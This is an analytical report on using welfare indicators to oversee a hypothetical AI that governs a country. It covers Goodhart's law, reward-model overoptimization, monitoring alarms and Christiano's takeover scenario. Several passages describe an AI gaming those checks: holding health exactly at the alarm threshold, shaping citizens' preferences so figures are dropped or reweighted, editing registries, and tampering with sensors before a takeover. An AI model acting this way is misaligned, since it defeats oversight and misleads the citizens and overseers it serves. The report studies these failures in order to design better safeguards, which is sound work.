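L is life expectancy in years, and g is national income per person in dollars, adjusted for prices. E is the average of two schooling scores: the years of school that adults have completed, divided by 15, and the years that a child starting school can expect, divided by 18. The logarithm (ln) means that an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one.

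A country can keep the same score while its people die younger. Take one with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $20,000 per person. If life expectancy falls to 77 and schooling doesn't change, the score stays level as long as H × Y does:

60 × ln(20,000/100) = 57 × ln(g/100)

Solving for g gives about $26,400, so a 32% rise in income cancels out the loss of three years of life. At 3% annual growth, incomes would rise that much in less than ten years, so an AI could preside over a medical disaster for most of a decade without lowering the index.

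The economist Martin Ravallion criticized these trade-offs. Until 2010 the index was a simple average of its parts, which let a gain in one fully make up for a loss in another. The new formula, which multiplies them, was meant to limit this. Ravallion pointed out that it also sharply reduced the value of a longer life in poor countries relative to rich ones. The extra income that counts for as much as one more year of life expectancy is roughly

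g × ln(g/100) / (L − 20)

This comes to about $1,770 a year per person in the country above. In a country with an income of $2,000 and a life expectancy of 63, it is about $140. Ravallion's own figure for Zimbabwe, whose income was then close to the minimum in the formula, was about 50 cents. He warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still improve its score with only a little economic growth.

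Few people would defend valuing a year of life at 50 cents. The index's designers never proposed that figure, which followed from a formula they had chosen for other reasons. Ravallion wanted the index's trade-offs to be explicit, which would at least let people object to them. An overseer could more simply look at life expectancy, schooling and income separately, since the United Nations also publishes a figure for each.

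### Lists proposed for AI

Engineers and AI researchers have begun to write their own lists. IEEE 7010-2020, an engineering association's recommended practice, asks developers to assess how an AI system affects well-being in areas that range from health and work to culture and government. It combines questions about how people feel with facts about their circumstances, and developers choose the indicators that suit their product. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that recommended such frameworks, but calls it an open question whether the existing frameworks and measures are sufficient. It adds that the right theory of well-being may vary with the setting. Choosing indicators to fit the setting makes sense for a video service but would be risky for a governing AI, which could choose the ones on which it did best.

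*Optimising for Flourishing* divides flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Some of its indicators, such as preventable deaths and household debt, would be hard to dispute. But it also suggests divorce and birth rates as signs of how relationships are going, and members of most parliaments would disagree about those. A falling divorce rate could mean that marriages are happier or that fewer women can afford to leave, and people disagree about whether a higher birth rate is desirable.

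In the paper's formula, total flourishing is a weighted sum of the six scores, with weights that add up to 1 and represent "societal weighting preferences". Because a gain in one area could hide a loss in another, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen would approve an AI project only if no important area fell below a threshold agreed beforehand, no affected group suffered an unacceptable loss, and the result held up under other reasonable weights. They imagine a company whose AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, while its workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning in their work. Under their rules, the company would have to redesign the project despite the profit.

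Ruan's theory of value for an economy with very advanced AI has similar thresholds, but Ruan deliberately left out equations. Ruan thinks people should first settle whose flourishing counts, over what period, and how to share it out, because a formula might hide those choices. The theory also requires a legitimate procedure for making them, and such a procedure is the hardest thing to obtain once an AI influences what people want.

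In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively promote flourishing, not merely avoid harm. They accept that a good life differs between cultures and individuals, and they worry that an AI with hidden ideas about flourishing would become paternalistic. They propose letting users and communities set the goals and having many separate bodies oversee AI instead of one. Having many overseers would help against an AI that shapes preferences, because one AI could less easily influence them all. Letting users set the goals helps less, because a user who has talked to an AI every day for years may choose the goals it taught her.

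Kazeev and Phan instead propose a minimum standard that no group may vote away. Under it, an AI should be competent at solving people's problems, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. They object to negotiating standards among everyone affected because people with bad values could write those values into the result. But their standard covers how an AI behaves rather than how people fare, so it cannot replace a list of welfare indicators. They acknowledge that judging results requires someone to choose which results count. Advice about education, for instance, could be judged by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. Their standard would still be useful while people debated the list, because they define honesty to exclude strategically incomplete answers as well as false ones.

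### How preference shaping can return through the list

None of these proposals solves the hardest problem, which is that a governing AI that shapes preferences can influence how people choose and use the indicators without falsifying records. Even if preference shaping does not change the death rate, the AI can influence whether people include it among the indicators, how much weight they give it, and what they do when it rises.

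The list could change without anyone intending to hide anything. Suppose an AI asks citizens every year which published statistics they find useful, and drops the least popular. Healthy people rarely look up how many elderly patients are in untreated pain, so the AI drops that figure. The suffering of those patients then has the zero weight that Sen warned about.

Weights can reverse a verdict on the same facts. Imagine that physical well-being falls by 6 points while emotional well-being rises by 4, and that nothing else changes. In the formula from *Optimising for Flourishing*, the result depends on the weights of these two items:

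- With weights of 0.25 each, the total changes by 0.25 × (−6) + 0.25 × 4 = −0.5.
- With 0.15 for physical and 0.35 for emotional well-being, it changes by 0.15 × (−6) + 0.35 × 4 = +0.5.

If the AI persuades the public to care more about feeling calm and less about physical health, a reported decline becomes a reported improvement.

The third decision is what counts as bad enough to act on. In the invented country, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 800 deaths between two years, so citizens might at first demand an inquiry into any larger difference. Some years later, they might come to feel that inquiries cause needless alarm and agree to raise the limit to 5,000. The death rate would still be accurate, but an error that killed 4,000 people a year would no longer trigger an inquiry.

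Some changes to the list of goods are justified. Adding internet access to India's priorities was an improvement, and a society might have good reasons to care less about length of life and more about how people spend their last months. Because a change shaped by the AI can produce the same list as a reasonable one, investigators could look at whether the change's supporters argued for it openly, whether people outside the AI's influence also found the arguments convincing, and whether the item that lost weight had been getting worse at the time. A proposal to stop publishing a figure deserves the most suspicion when the figure has just worsened.

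### Fixing the list before handing over power

One reply is to choose the items, weights and limits before the AI can influence anyone. Citizens would choose them according to their existing values, and the AI would have to meet these standards even if it later persuaded the citizens' children to reject them.

Freezing the list of goods would make its present mistakes permanent. Nussbaum wrote in 2003 that about half of American states still did not treat rape within marriage as genuine rape. If those states had frozen their definition of violent crime a few decades earlier, their statistics would have kept omitting these victims even after almost everyone recognized the wrong. People today are probably making similar mistakes, and they can't keep those mistakes out of the list without knowing what they are.

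A better version would let citizens vote to track something new at any time, but require the statistical office to keep publishing everything on the original list. This allows for moral progress of the kind Sen described, where people notice something they had overlooked. It works less well when an original item was a mistake. If the founders had counted a high birth rate as success, their descendants would have to keep publishing it, though they could add a note saying they no longer valued it.

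The founders' choice may also be unrepresentative. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) points out that asking communities to set an AI's values puts the work on them, and that the quality of the outcome may depend on whether they have the institutions to organize a debate. A list written in a hurry before an AI took office would probably reflect the views of the groups already best organized.

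### Keeping only what nearly everyone accepts

Another reply is to keep the list short. Early death, serious disease, hunger and violent injury are bad on almost any view. Nussbaum hopes for similar agreement on her whole list, which she thinks people with different religions and philosophies can each endorse for their own reasons. Such agreement is more plausible for the first two or three items on her list than for concern for other species.

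Sen's objection to permanent lists has less force when a short list is used only to detect serious errors. Such a list can be useful without covering every good, and using it doesn't imply that the goods it omits are worthless.

But a short list would miss errors in the areas where people disagree most, including some of the most important. All four philosophical lists include close relationships and control over one's own life, and hospital records don't reliably capture either. The narrower the list, the more an AI could neglect without anyone noticing, and if people rewarded the AI for its scores, it would have a reason to neglect whatever the list left out.

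Agreement can also shrink. If the rule is to keep whatever nearly everyone accepts, an AI can remove an item by persuading a modest minority. If the rule requires 95% support, for example, the AI could remove hunger from the list by convincing 6% of the population that hunger builds character. The rule therefore also needs a fixed date for judging agreement, which gives it some of the drawbacks of deciding in advance.

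### Publishing the items separately

The last reply is to publish every item separately. Nobody would have to agree on how many dollars a year of life is worth, and growth in incomes could not hide a fall in life expectancy. In the example with physical and emotional well-being, citizens would see a fall of 6 and a rise of 4 and could judge for themselves.

Statisticians could help them by reporting how far the conclusion depends on the weights. In that example, things have got worse overall if physical well-being gets more than 40% of the two items' combined weight. This includes the case where the two count equally, so someone defending the AI would have to argue for giving physical well-being less than 40%. If every item declines, things have got worse whatever the weights.

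When indicators are reported separately, some will get worse by chance. Suppose each has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in a given year and they vary independently. With 10 indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 100, it is over 99%. Overseers could demand stronger evidence from each indicator, but would then miss smaller harms. To keep the overall chance at 5% with 100 indicators, they would have to ignore any change in annual deaths smaller than about 1,400, compared with about 800 if they watched deaths alone. This favors using a few dozen indicators rather than several hundred, or applying the stricter test only to the less important ones.

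A long table of figures also gives a government a favorable result to cite every year. Ministers already quote favorable statistics selectively, and an AI that talked to each citizen could cite accurate figures on waiting times to one and on incomes to another. Publishing the items separately lets readers decide how much each one matters, but their overall judgment is independent of the AI only if it has not influenced those decisions.

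Disagreement over which goods to measure may not matter much for starting an inquiry. A law could require one whenever life expectancy falls two years in a row, however well everything else is going, and nobody would need to compare years of life with dollars. That comparison becomes unavoidable after the inquiry reports. If it finds that the AI moved money from emergency wards to home services, and most citizens say they prefer the home services even though more people die, the indicators cannot determine whether to respect that preference or treat it as part of the damage, so someone must decide.

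## Mathematical models of indicators under optimization

Welfare indicators might stop being informative once a powerful system began acting on them, even if everyone agreed on which ones to watch. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later, broader wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

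Some measures still work well after they become targets. Others fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

### Four ways an indicator can fail

An indicator usually equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest score is partly picking the luckiest error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. Suppose a governing AI tries a different health program in each of many districts of 50,000 people, where about 400 people normally die each year and chance produces a standard deviation of 20. If the programs' true effects have a standard deviation of 10 deaths, the best estimate of a program's true effect is

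observed effect × 10² / (10² + 20²)

A program followed by 50 fewer deaths than average therefore probably prevented about 10. The AI would still be right to prefer that program, as long as it didn't expect the program to save 50 lives everywhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about AI agents, treats this as the easiest variant to handle, because Bayes' rule corrects for it.

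In extremal Goodhart, the indicator tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among hungry villagers, heavier people tend to be better nourished, so average body weight is a reasonable sign of progress. An AI that kept raising it would eventually make people obese. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as especially worrying because the indicator can stop tracking the goal abruptly and with little warning.

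Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the indicator without changing whatever made it informative. Children who attend medical check-ups may be healthier than others mainly because their parents are attentive. If an AI makes check-ups compulsory, attendance may reach 100%, but the parents will be no more attentive. The attendance figures will also stop showing which children are at risk.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Hospital managers whose pay depends on low death rates could turn away the sickest patients. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this to Campbell's law, which holds that the pressure to corrupt a social indicator grows as officials rely on it more. They also tell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

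A well-meaning AI could still choose programs that scored well by luck, push an indicator outside its useful range, or act on the wrong cause. The managers and contractors it governs through might cheat even if it did not.

### Goods missing from the objective

An indicator can also cause harm through what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a world with L goods and an AI whose objective mentions only some of them. They assumed that:

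1. more of any good is better;
2. resources are limited, and more of any good uses up some of them;
3. each good k has a lowest possible level, bₖ;
4. the AI eventually raises its objective as far as resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every good missing from the objective ends at its lowest level:

sₖ* = bₖ

Here sₖ* is the final amount of an omitted good k. The proof is that if sₖ* were above its minimum, the AI could give up a little of good k and use the resources to get more of something in its objective, so it would not have finished optimizing.

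This might be tolerable if the lowest level is not too bad. The second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. It applies if, for every level of value u, the feasible states of the world worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, for any u, full optimization leaves people with less than u, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that having closed and bounded sets is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee. The sets are typically closed and bounded when each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, or takes more resources to produce.

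They illustrated the theorem with a website valued for its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. Whichever two of these the designers put in the objective, total value eventually fell below its starting point.

The assumptions are plausible in the long run but can fail for a while. Teaching people to read may improve both their health and their control over their lives, so an AI pursuing health alone might improve both for decades. The fourth assumption is also strong, because an AI might stop well short of the maximum.

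### A worked example

Suppose a society has 10 units of resources to divide between health (h) and autonomy (a), and that the true value of the result is

V = √h + √a

Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The table shows what happens as an AI that targets health moves resources out of autonomy.

| Health | Autonomy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
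| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Raising health makes people better off until it reaches 5. Going from 5 to 8 then reduces true value by only about 5%, but going from 9 to 10 reduces it by 21%. True value is at its lowest in the table when the health indicator is highest, and autonomy is then at its minimum, as the first theorem requires. The loss is limited because autonomy can't fall below zero here. It could be unlimited only if people could end up much worse off than they would be with no autonomy at all.

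One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered is to have the AI hold every omitted good at its current level. If the society started with 2 units of health, 5 of autonomy and 3 unused, an AI that raised health while keeping autonomy at 5 would reach the best split. But nobody can list everything the AI should leave alone.

The other remedy is to revise the objective often, each time naming the goods that people would benefit most from increasing. If people have 8 units of health and 2 of autonomy, a little more autonomy adds twice as much value as the same amount of health, so they would tell the AI to pursue autonomy for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this produces steady improvement if the AI moves slowly enough between revisions and never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the only safe plan in the worst case is to switch the AI off immediately.

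To revise the objective, people must also see how much of each good they have and know how much each one matters. An AI that shapes their preferences could prevent this.

### The same indicator as a check

Now suppose health is only a check, with an alarm that goes off if it falls below 4. The AI pursues its own idea of value, which contains an error: it cares about monuments, which do nothing for anyone. It maximizes

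√h + √a + w√p

where p is spending on monuments and w is the size of the error. The AI then spends on health, autonomy and monuments in the ratio 1 : 1 : w², so health gets 10/(2 + w²) units.

| Size of error (w) | True value if the AI ignores the alarm | Alarm? | True value if it keeps health at 4 or more | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | No | 4.47 | No |
| 0.5 | 4.22 | No | 4.22 | No |
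| 1 | 3.65 | Yes | 3.73 | No |
| 2 | 2.58 | Yes | 3.10 | No |
| Very large | Near 0 | Yes | Near 2 | No |

If the AI ignores the alarm, the check works well. Any error larger than about 0.71 sets it off, and smaller errors reduce true value by at most 11%, from 4.47 to 4.00. The overseers don't need to know anything about monuments, because a large enough error of this kind diverts resources from everything else, including health.

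But an AI that keeps health at exactly 4 can spend the other 6 units on its mistaken aim. True value then falls to √4 + √0 = 2 without setting off the alarm. This is better than the near-zero value the same AI could produce with no check, but worse than the 3.16 from an AI that maximizes health. Whether a check is safer than a target therefore depends on whether the AI is roughly right to begin with and whether it adjusts its behavior to the alarm.

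The alarm also can't detect an AI whose only error is to undervalue autonomy, since that AI would spend more on health, not less.

### How a check becomes a target

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar point about developing AI. Suppose only 10% of a team's training ideas produce an aligned AI, and the team has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. If the team uses the test only at the end and discards every AI that fails, about 9 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs will pass out of 100 attempts, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

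If the team instead trains its AIs to pass the test, the chance is probably still about 10%. The essay assumes that a small change is enough to make a misaligned AI that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned. It compares this to finding someone who speaks French. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence works well, but advertising a £1 million prize for a translation attracts people who look up the answer.

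The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, while the 10% figure is an informed guess about how training works. The advantage also shrinks when aligned AIs are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of AIs are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%.

Only 18% of the AIs in the first example pass, so if the team discarded every failure, it would need between five and six attempts on average. If each attempt meant five years governing a country, finding an AI that passed would take nearly 30 years. Overseers would be strongly tempted to correct the AI they had instead.

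An indicator used as a check becomes a target when overseers use it to correct the AI. The AI with an error of size 1 gives 3.33 units each to health, autonomy and monuments. The alarm goes off, and the overseers retrain the AI until health is back at 4. If the additional 0.67 comes from monuments, true value rises from 3.65 to 3.83. If it comes from autonomy, true value falls slightly, to 3.63. The alarm stops in both cases, so overseers who look only at health can't tell which has happened.

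The problem gets worse with repeated alarms. Suppose that after each alarm, 40 possible changes to the AI would restore the reading, but only 10 of them would fix the underlying fault. Overseers who accept the first change that restores the reading have a 25% chance of a real repair. After three alarms, the chance that all three repairs were real is under 2%, even if the AI never tried to deceive anyone.

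Overseers can slow this down by using the alarm only to start an inquiry and using other evidence to decide whether a repair worked. In the example, they would ask where the extra resources for health came from. But if they always reject repairs that fail some second measure, that measure will gradually become a target too.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, argues that training and testing were never cleanly separated, because ordinary training objectives already include many rough proxies for alignment. It suggests training on some proxies and reserving others for testing. This suits a governing AI, which could hardly run hospitals well without paying attention to health. The AI might aim for short waiting times and high vaccination rates, while independent examiners measured the blood pressure of a random sample of citizens and kept the results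 from it.

### How a test wears out

Machine learning researchers face a simple version of this problem. They usually train a system on one set of data and test it on another, called a holdout set. The test is reliable the first time, but if they use the results to choose what to try next, they gradually fit their system to the chance features of that holdout set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. In its experiment, 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records each had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip. The attributes could not predict the label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes that appeared to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a system that scored over 63% on the holdout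 set.

Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a result, such as a system's accuracy on the training data.
2. The program compares it with the result on the holdout set.
3. If the two are close, the program just returns the training result, which tells the analyst very little about the holdout set.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the holdout result with some noise and deducts one from a budget.
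5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the same experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from fitting the holdout set and gave a valid estimate of accuracy. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of those questions reveal a discrepancy.

Dwork and colleagues also explained why short answers help. An analyst who has received k yes-or-no answers has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences, each of which could lead to a different next analysis. Suppose that an analysis chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of being misled by the holdout set. After 10 answers, the chance is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After 20 answers, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is much lower if alarms are rare. If at most 2 of those 20 answers were alarms, only 211 sequences are possible,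 and the chance is at most about 0.02%.

Overseers could therefore tell the AI only whether an alarm had gone off, vary the exact threshold at random, and limit how many times they correct the AI before bringing in new indicators. But citizens can't hold anyone to account using figures they aren't allowed to see. These rules would also work badly for deaths, which an AI running the hospitals could count for itself.

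The guarantee doesn't carry over to a whole country, either, because Dwork and colleagues assumed that the population behind the data stays the same while the analyst studies it. Next year's deaths are new data, so a governing AI is less likely to overfit to chance patterns in old records. But it can change the country, including how the death rate relates to everything else that matters to people. Even death figures that nobody had used before wouldn't reveal lost autonomy.

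### Optimizing a model of what people like

Developers often train a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, also called a preference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this proxy fails as optimization increases, by tracking true quality as the chatbot's reward model score rose. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models.

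They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. The other was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. For the second method, the true score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's behavior has moved from its starting point, α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy stops working. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, returns to its starting point at d = 4 and becomes negative after that. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. In the health example, value also rises, reaching 4.47, and then falls.

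Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Gao and colleagues attributed the later fall in the true score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They reasoned that if the proxy had only the simplest kind of regressional error, the true score would have kept rising.

They also calculated the benefit of training a new reward model at intervals. If the formula for reinforcement learning stays the same each time, dividing the optimization into k rounds raises the final score by βd × log(k). Going from 1 round to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 100. This supports revising indicators periodically, though additional revisions bring diminishing returns.

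Later work suggests that the pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that don't train such a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as its closest forerunner, and defines overoptimization as the stage where the true score falls as the proxy score rises.

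The 2022 experiment left out two problems that matter for a governing AI. Gao and colleagues thought their models, based on GPT-3, were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models. The experiment also used an AI in place of humans, so the "true" score was fixed, whereas a governing AI could also change what people approve of.

### When indicators hold up

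Recent theory helps explain why some indicators survive optimization. Write the indicator M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimizing an indicator depends on how common very large errors are. Wealth has a heavy tail because some people are thousands of times richer than average, whereas adult height has a light tail because nobody is ten times as tall as average. If errors have a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, an extremely high reading is more likely to come from a huge error than from real success.

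Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguished four outcomes as optimization increases:

- *No Goodhart*: the indicator keeps tracking the goal, which reaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the indicator tracks the goal less and less closely, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below its maximum, however high the indicator goes.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

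They showed that the outcome is benign when the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, the goal accounts for about 80% of an extremely high reading. Such an indicator would remain useful as a target, even though its correlation with the goal approaches zero among the highest readings.

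They also constructed a case with the worst outcome, in which large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. The expected value of the goal, given a reading above some high level m, is then approximately

(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. If b is 3, doubling m cuts the goal to a quarter. If b is 4, it cuts the goal to an eighth. The lighter tail does more damage here, the reverse of what happens when the errors are independent of the goal. Overseers would therefore need to know when errors occur as well as how large they can get.

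This is an argument for keeping the death registry outside the AI's control. Clerks who work independently of the AI will miss a few deaths and count others twice, but they are unlikely to miss half of them. If the AI could edit the registry, errors could be of any size and would be most likely when deaths were high.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that training doesn't produce a system that fully satisfies the objective its developers chose, and that this objective is at best a proxy for what they want. Simply instructing a governing AI not to adjust its behavior to the alarm might therefore fail.

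*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, defined as an outcome much worse than the AI could have produced without knowing anything about the world or what people want. In the paper's example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, while a superintelligent robot maximizing a random objective might rearrange the whole world to satisfy it.

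To avoid this, the designers would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The weights in a list of 30 welfare indicators, each chosen from 1,000 possible values, convey only about 300 bits. On this view, such a list would be a dangerous sole objective for a very capable AI. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount would avert the catastrophe and still produce valuable results, but this may be of limited use to a country that hands over its institutions, since it presumably does so because it wants a very capable AI.

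The theorem applies to an objective that the AI maximizes, so it doesn't directly count against using the same list as a check. It becomes relevant if repeated corrections turn the list into the AI's real objective.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more moderate position that proxies don't always become harmful when maximized, although a correlation between a proxy and a goal in existing data doesn't show that maximizing one will maximize the other. It recommends testing each proxy under the pressures it will face in use. For welfare indicators, this could mean asking a separate AI to improve each figure in a simulated health service by any available means, then examining what it did. A simulation would omit many of the tricks possible in a real country, so passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it.

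### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes how a whole society could slide from useful indicators to misleading ones. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, but badly for goals they can't, such as helping the voter work out which candidate would improve society. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap, because it can try far more strategies than people can. His other examples include raising reported life satisfaction rather than helping people live good lives, and reducing reported crimes rather than reducing crime.

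In Christiano's scenario, people notice early failures and fix them by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. As society becomes more complicated, they can no longer work out the fixes themselves, so they hand that job to AI too, which judges its success by another measure. People really do get richer for a while, and informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that stopped relying on AI in this way would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano adds that one of the system's measurable goals is to "appear to be prosperous."

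In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Carl Shulman doubted that such a society would last long. He predicted that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo this kind of manipulation, and that people without such AI would soon lose control almost completely. He also asked whether an AI judged by what its cameras showed would tamper with the cameras.

Christiano replied that his median expectation was for people to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would probably still build systems at first that avoided killing people or tampering with sensors. But he agreed with Shulman that a robot takeover would follow soon, perhaps after about a year. Until then, people would have to understand complicated facts about society to recognize the failure, rather than check whether robots were killing anyone.

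This is a difficult case for objective indicators, because the death rate could be accurate and low while people lost control of their society. The takeover would be easier to detect if many people began to die, but by then the overseers might no longer be able to stop the AI.

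## Health and economic statistics distorted by targets

Governments have judged surgeons, hospitals and whole health systems by death rates for decades, so there is a record to compare with the mathematical models. Under this pressure, a figure can improve because people are healthier, because officials have reclassified the same events, or because the harm has moved to patients, places or dates that the figure leaves out. These effects often occur together, and the figure alone can't show how much each contributed.

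### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York began publishing death rates for each hospital's coronary bypass operations, which route blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published its own report cards that year. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. But surgeons usually know more about a patient's condition than the statisticians do, so they can improve their scores by turning away patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

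Early studies of New York reported dramatic improvements. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, objected that those studies had followed only the patients who got the operation. They also followed about 1.77 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a heart attack is an emergency, and hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. Dranove and colleagues then estimated

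effect = (change in New York and Pennsylvania) − (change in other states)

The paper measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. From 1990 to 1994, this cost fell 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed among those in other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. Surgeons in the two states had evidently shifted towards healthier patients. In a survey that the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

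Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point, much as the early studies had found. Among all heart attack patients, deaths rose by about 0.45 points from a base of 33%, though that rise could be due to chance. The clearest harm was to heart attack patients who had been in the hospital the year before. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by more than 2 points, from a base of 9.4%.

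A hospital's published death rate can fall while more of its patients die. Suppose a hospital sees 200 very sick patients, of whom 10% die with surgery and 15% without it, and 800 healthier ones, of whom 2% die either way.

| | Operations on very sick patients | Operations on healthier patients | Published death rate | Deaths among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before report cards | 200 | 400 | 4.7% | 36 |
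| After report cards | 100 | 500 | 3.3% | 41 |

The report cards also did some good. The sickest heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, but their data covered at most the first four years. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might improve or give up the operation. The researchers suggested reporting on everyone with an illness instead of only those who had a procedure, which would leave hospitals less room to choose their patients.

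### Infant deaths in Cuba

Cuba's official infant mortality rate, one of the health ministry's most important indicators, fell from 38.7 per 1,000 live births in 1970 to 4.0 in 2017, according to OnCuba News' *Why has infant mortality increased in Cuba?* In 2004 the rate was 5.79, close to the European average, although Cuba was much poorer.

The infant mortality rate counts babies who are born alive and die within a year. It leaves out late fetal deaths, in which a fetus weighing at least 500 grams dies before birth. If a doctor records a baby who dies minutes after birth as a stillbirth, the official rate goes down.

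*Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health* (Gonzalez and Gilleskie, 2017) compared late fetal deaths with deaths in the first week of life, in Cuba and in European countries that used similar definitions. The two have many of the same causes, so they tend to rise and fall together. In 2004, the European countries had between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for every first-week death, while Cuba had 6.1. Cuba's reported rate of first-week deaths was below the European average, but its rate of late fetal deaths was about three times the European average. Cuba's ratio was above 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012.

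To correct the rate, Gonzalez and Gilleskie assumed that Cuba had counted the two kinds of death correctly in total and had only divided them wrongly. If P is the total and r is the true ratio of late fetal to first-week deaths, then

first-week deaths = P / (1 + r)

Cuba reported about 15.1 late fetal and first-week deaths combined per 1,000 live births. If its ratio of late fetal to first-week deaths matched the European median of 1.8, first-week deaths would be 5.4 per 1,000 instead of the reported 2.1, and infant mortality would be about 9.1 instead of 5.8. With the highest and lowest European ratios, infant mortality would be about 7.4 and 11.1, respectively.

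The correction assumes that Cuba resembles richer countries in this respect. Cuba might also have counted some late abortions as fetal deaths, though its published definitions suggest otherwise. Hospitals can classify deaths around birth inconsistently even without a target, and *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death* warns that local differences may affect the reported rates of American states. But ordinary inconsistency seems unlikely to produce a ratio twice as high as any in Europe, in the direction that makes the official rate look better.

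Gonzalez and Gilleskie couldn't tell from the data why the ratio was so high, but Berdine, Geloso and Powell argue in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* that data manipulation exaggerates Cuba's achievements. A passage quoted by Econlib blames the manipulation on the targets the government sets for doctors, and says that pressuring women to end risky pregnancies also lowers the infant mortality rate. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports that over 99% of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the fetal heart, and that many pregnancies end in abortion when the scan finds a serious defect. These abortions lower the rate by the same amount whether the woman chose freely or gave in to pressure, so the rate can't reveal coercion.

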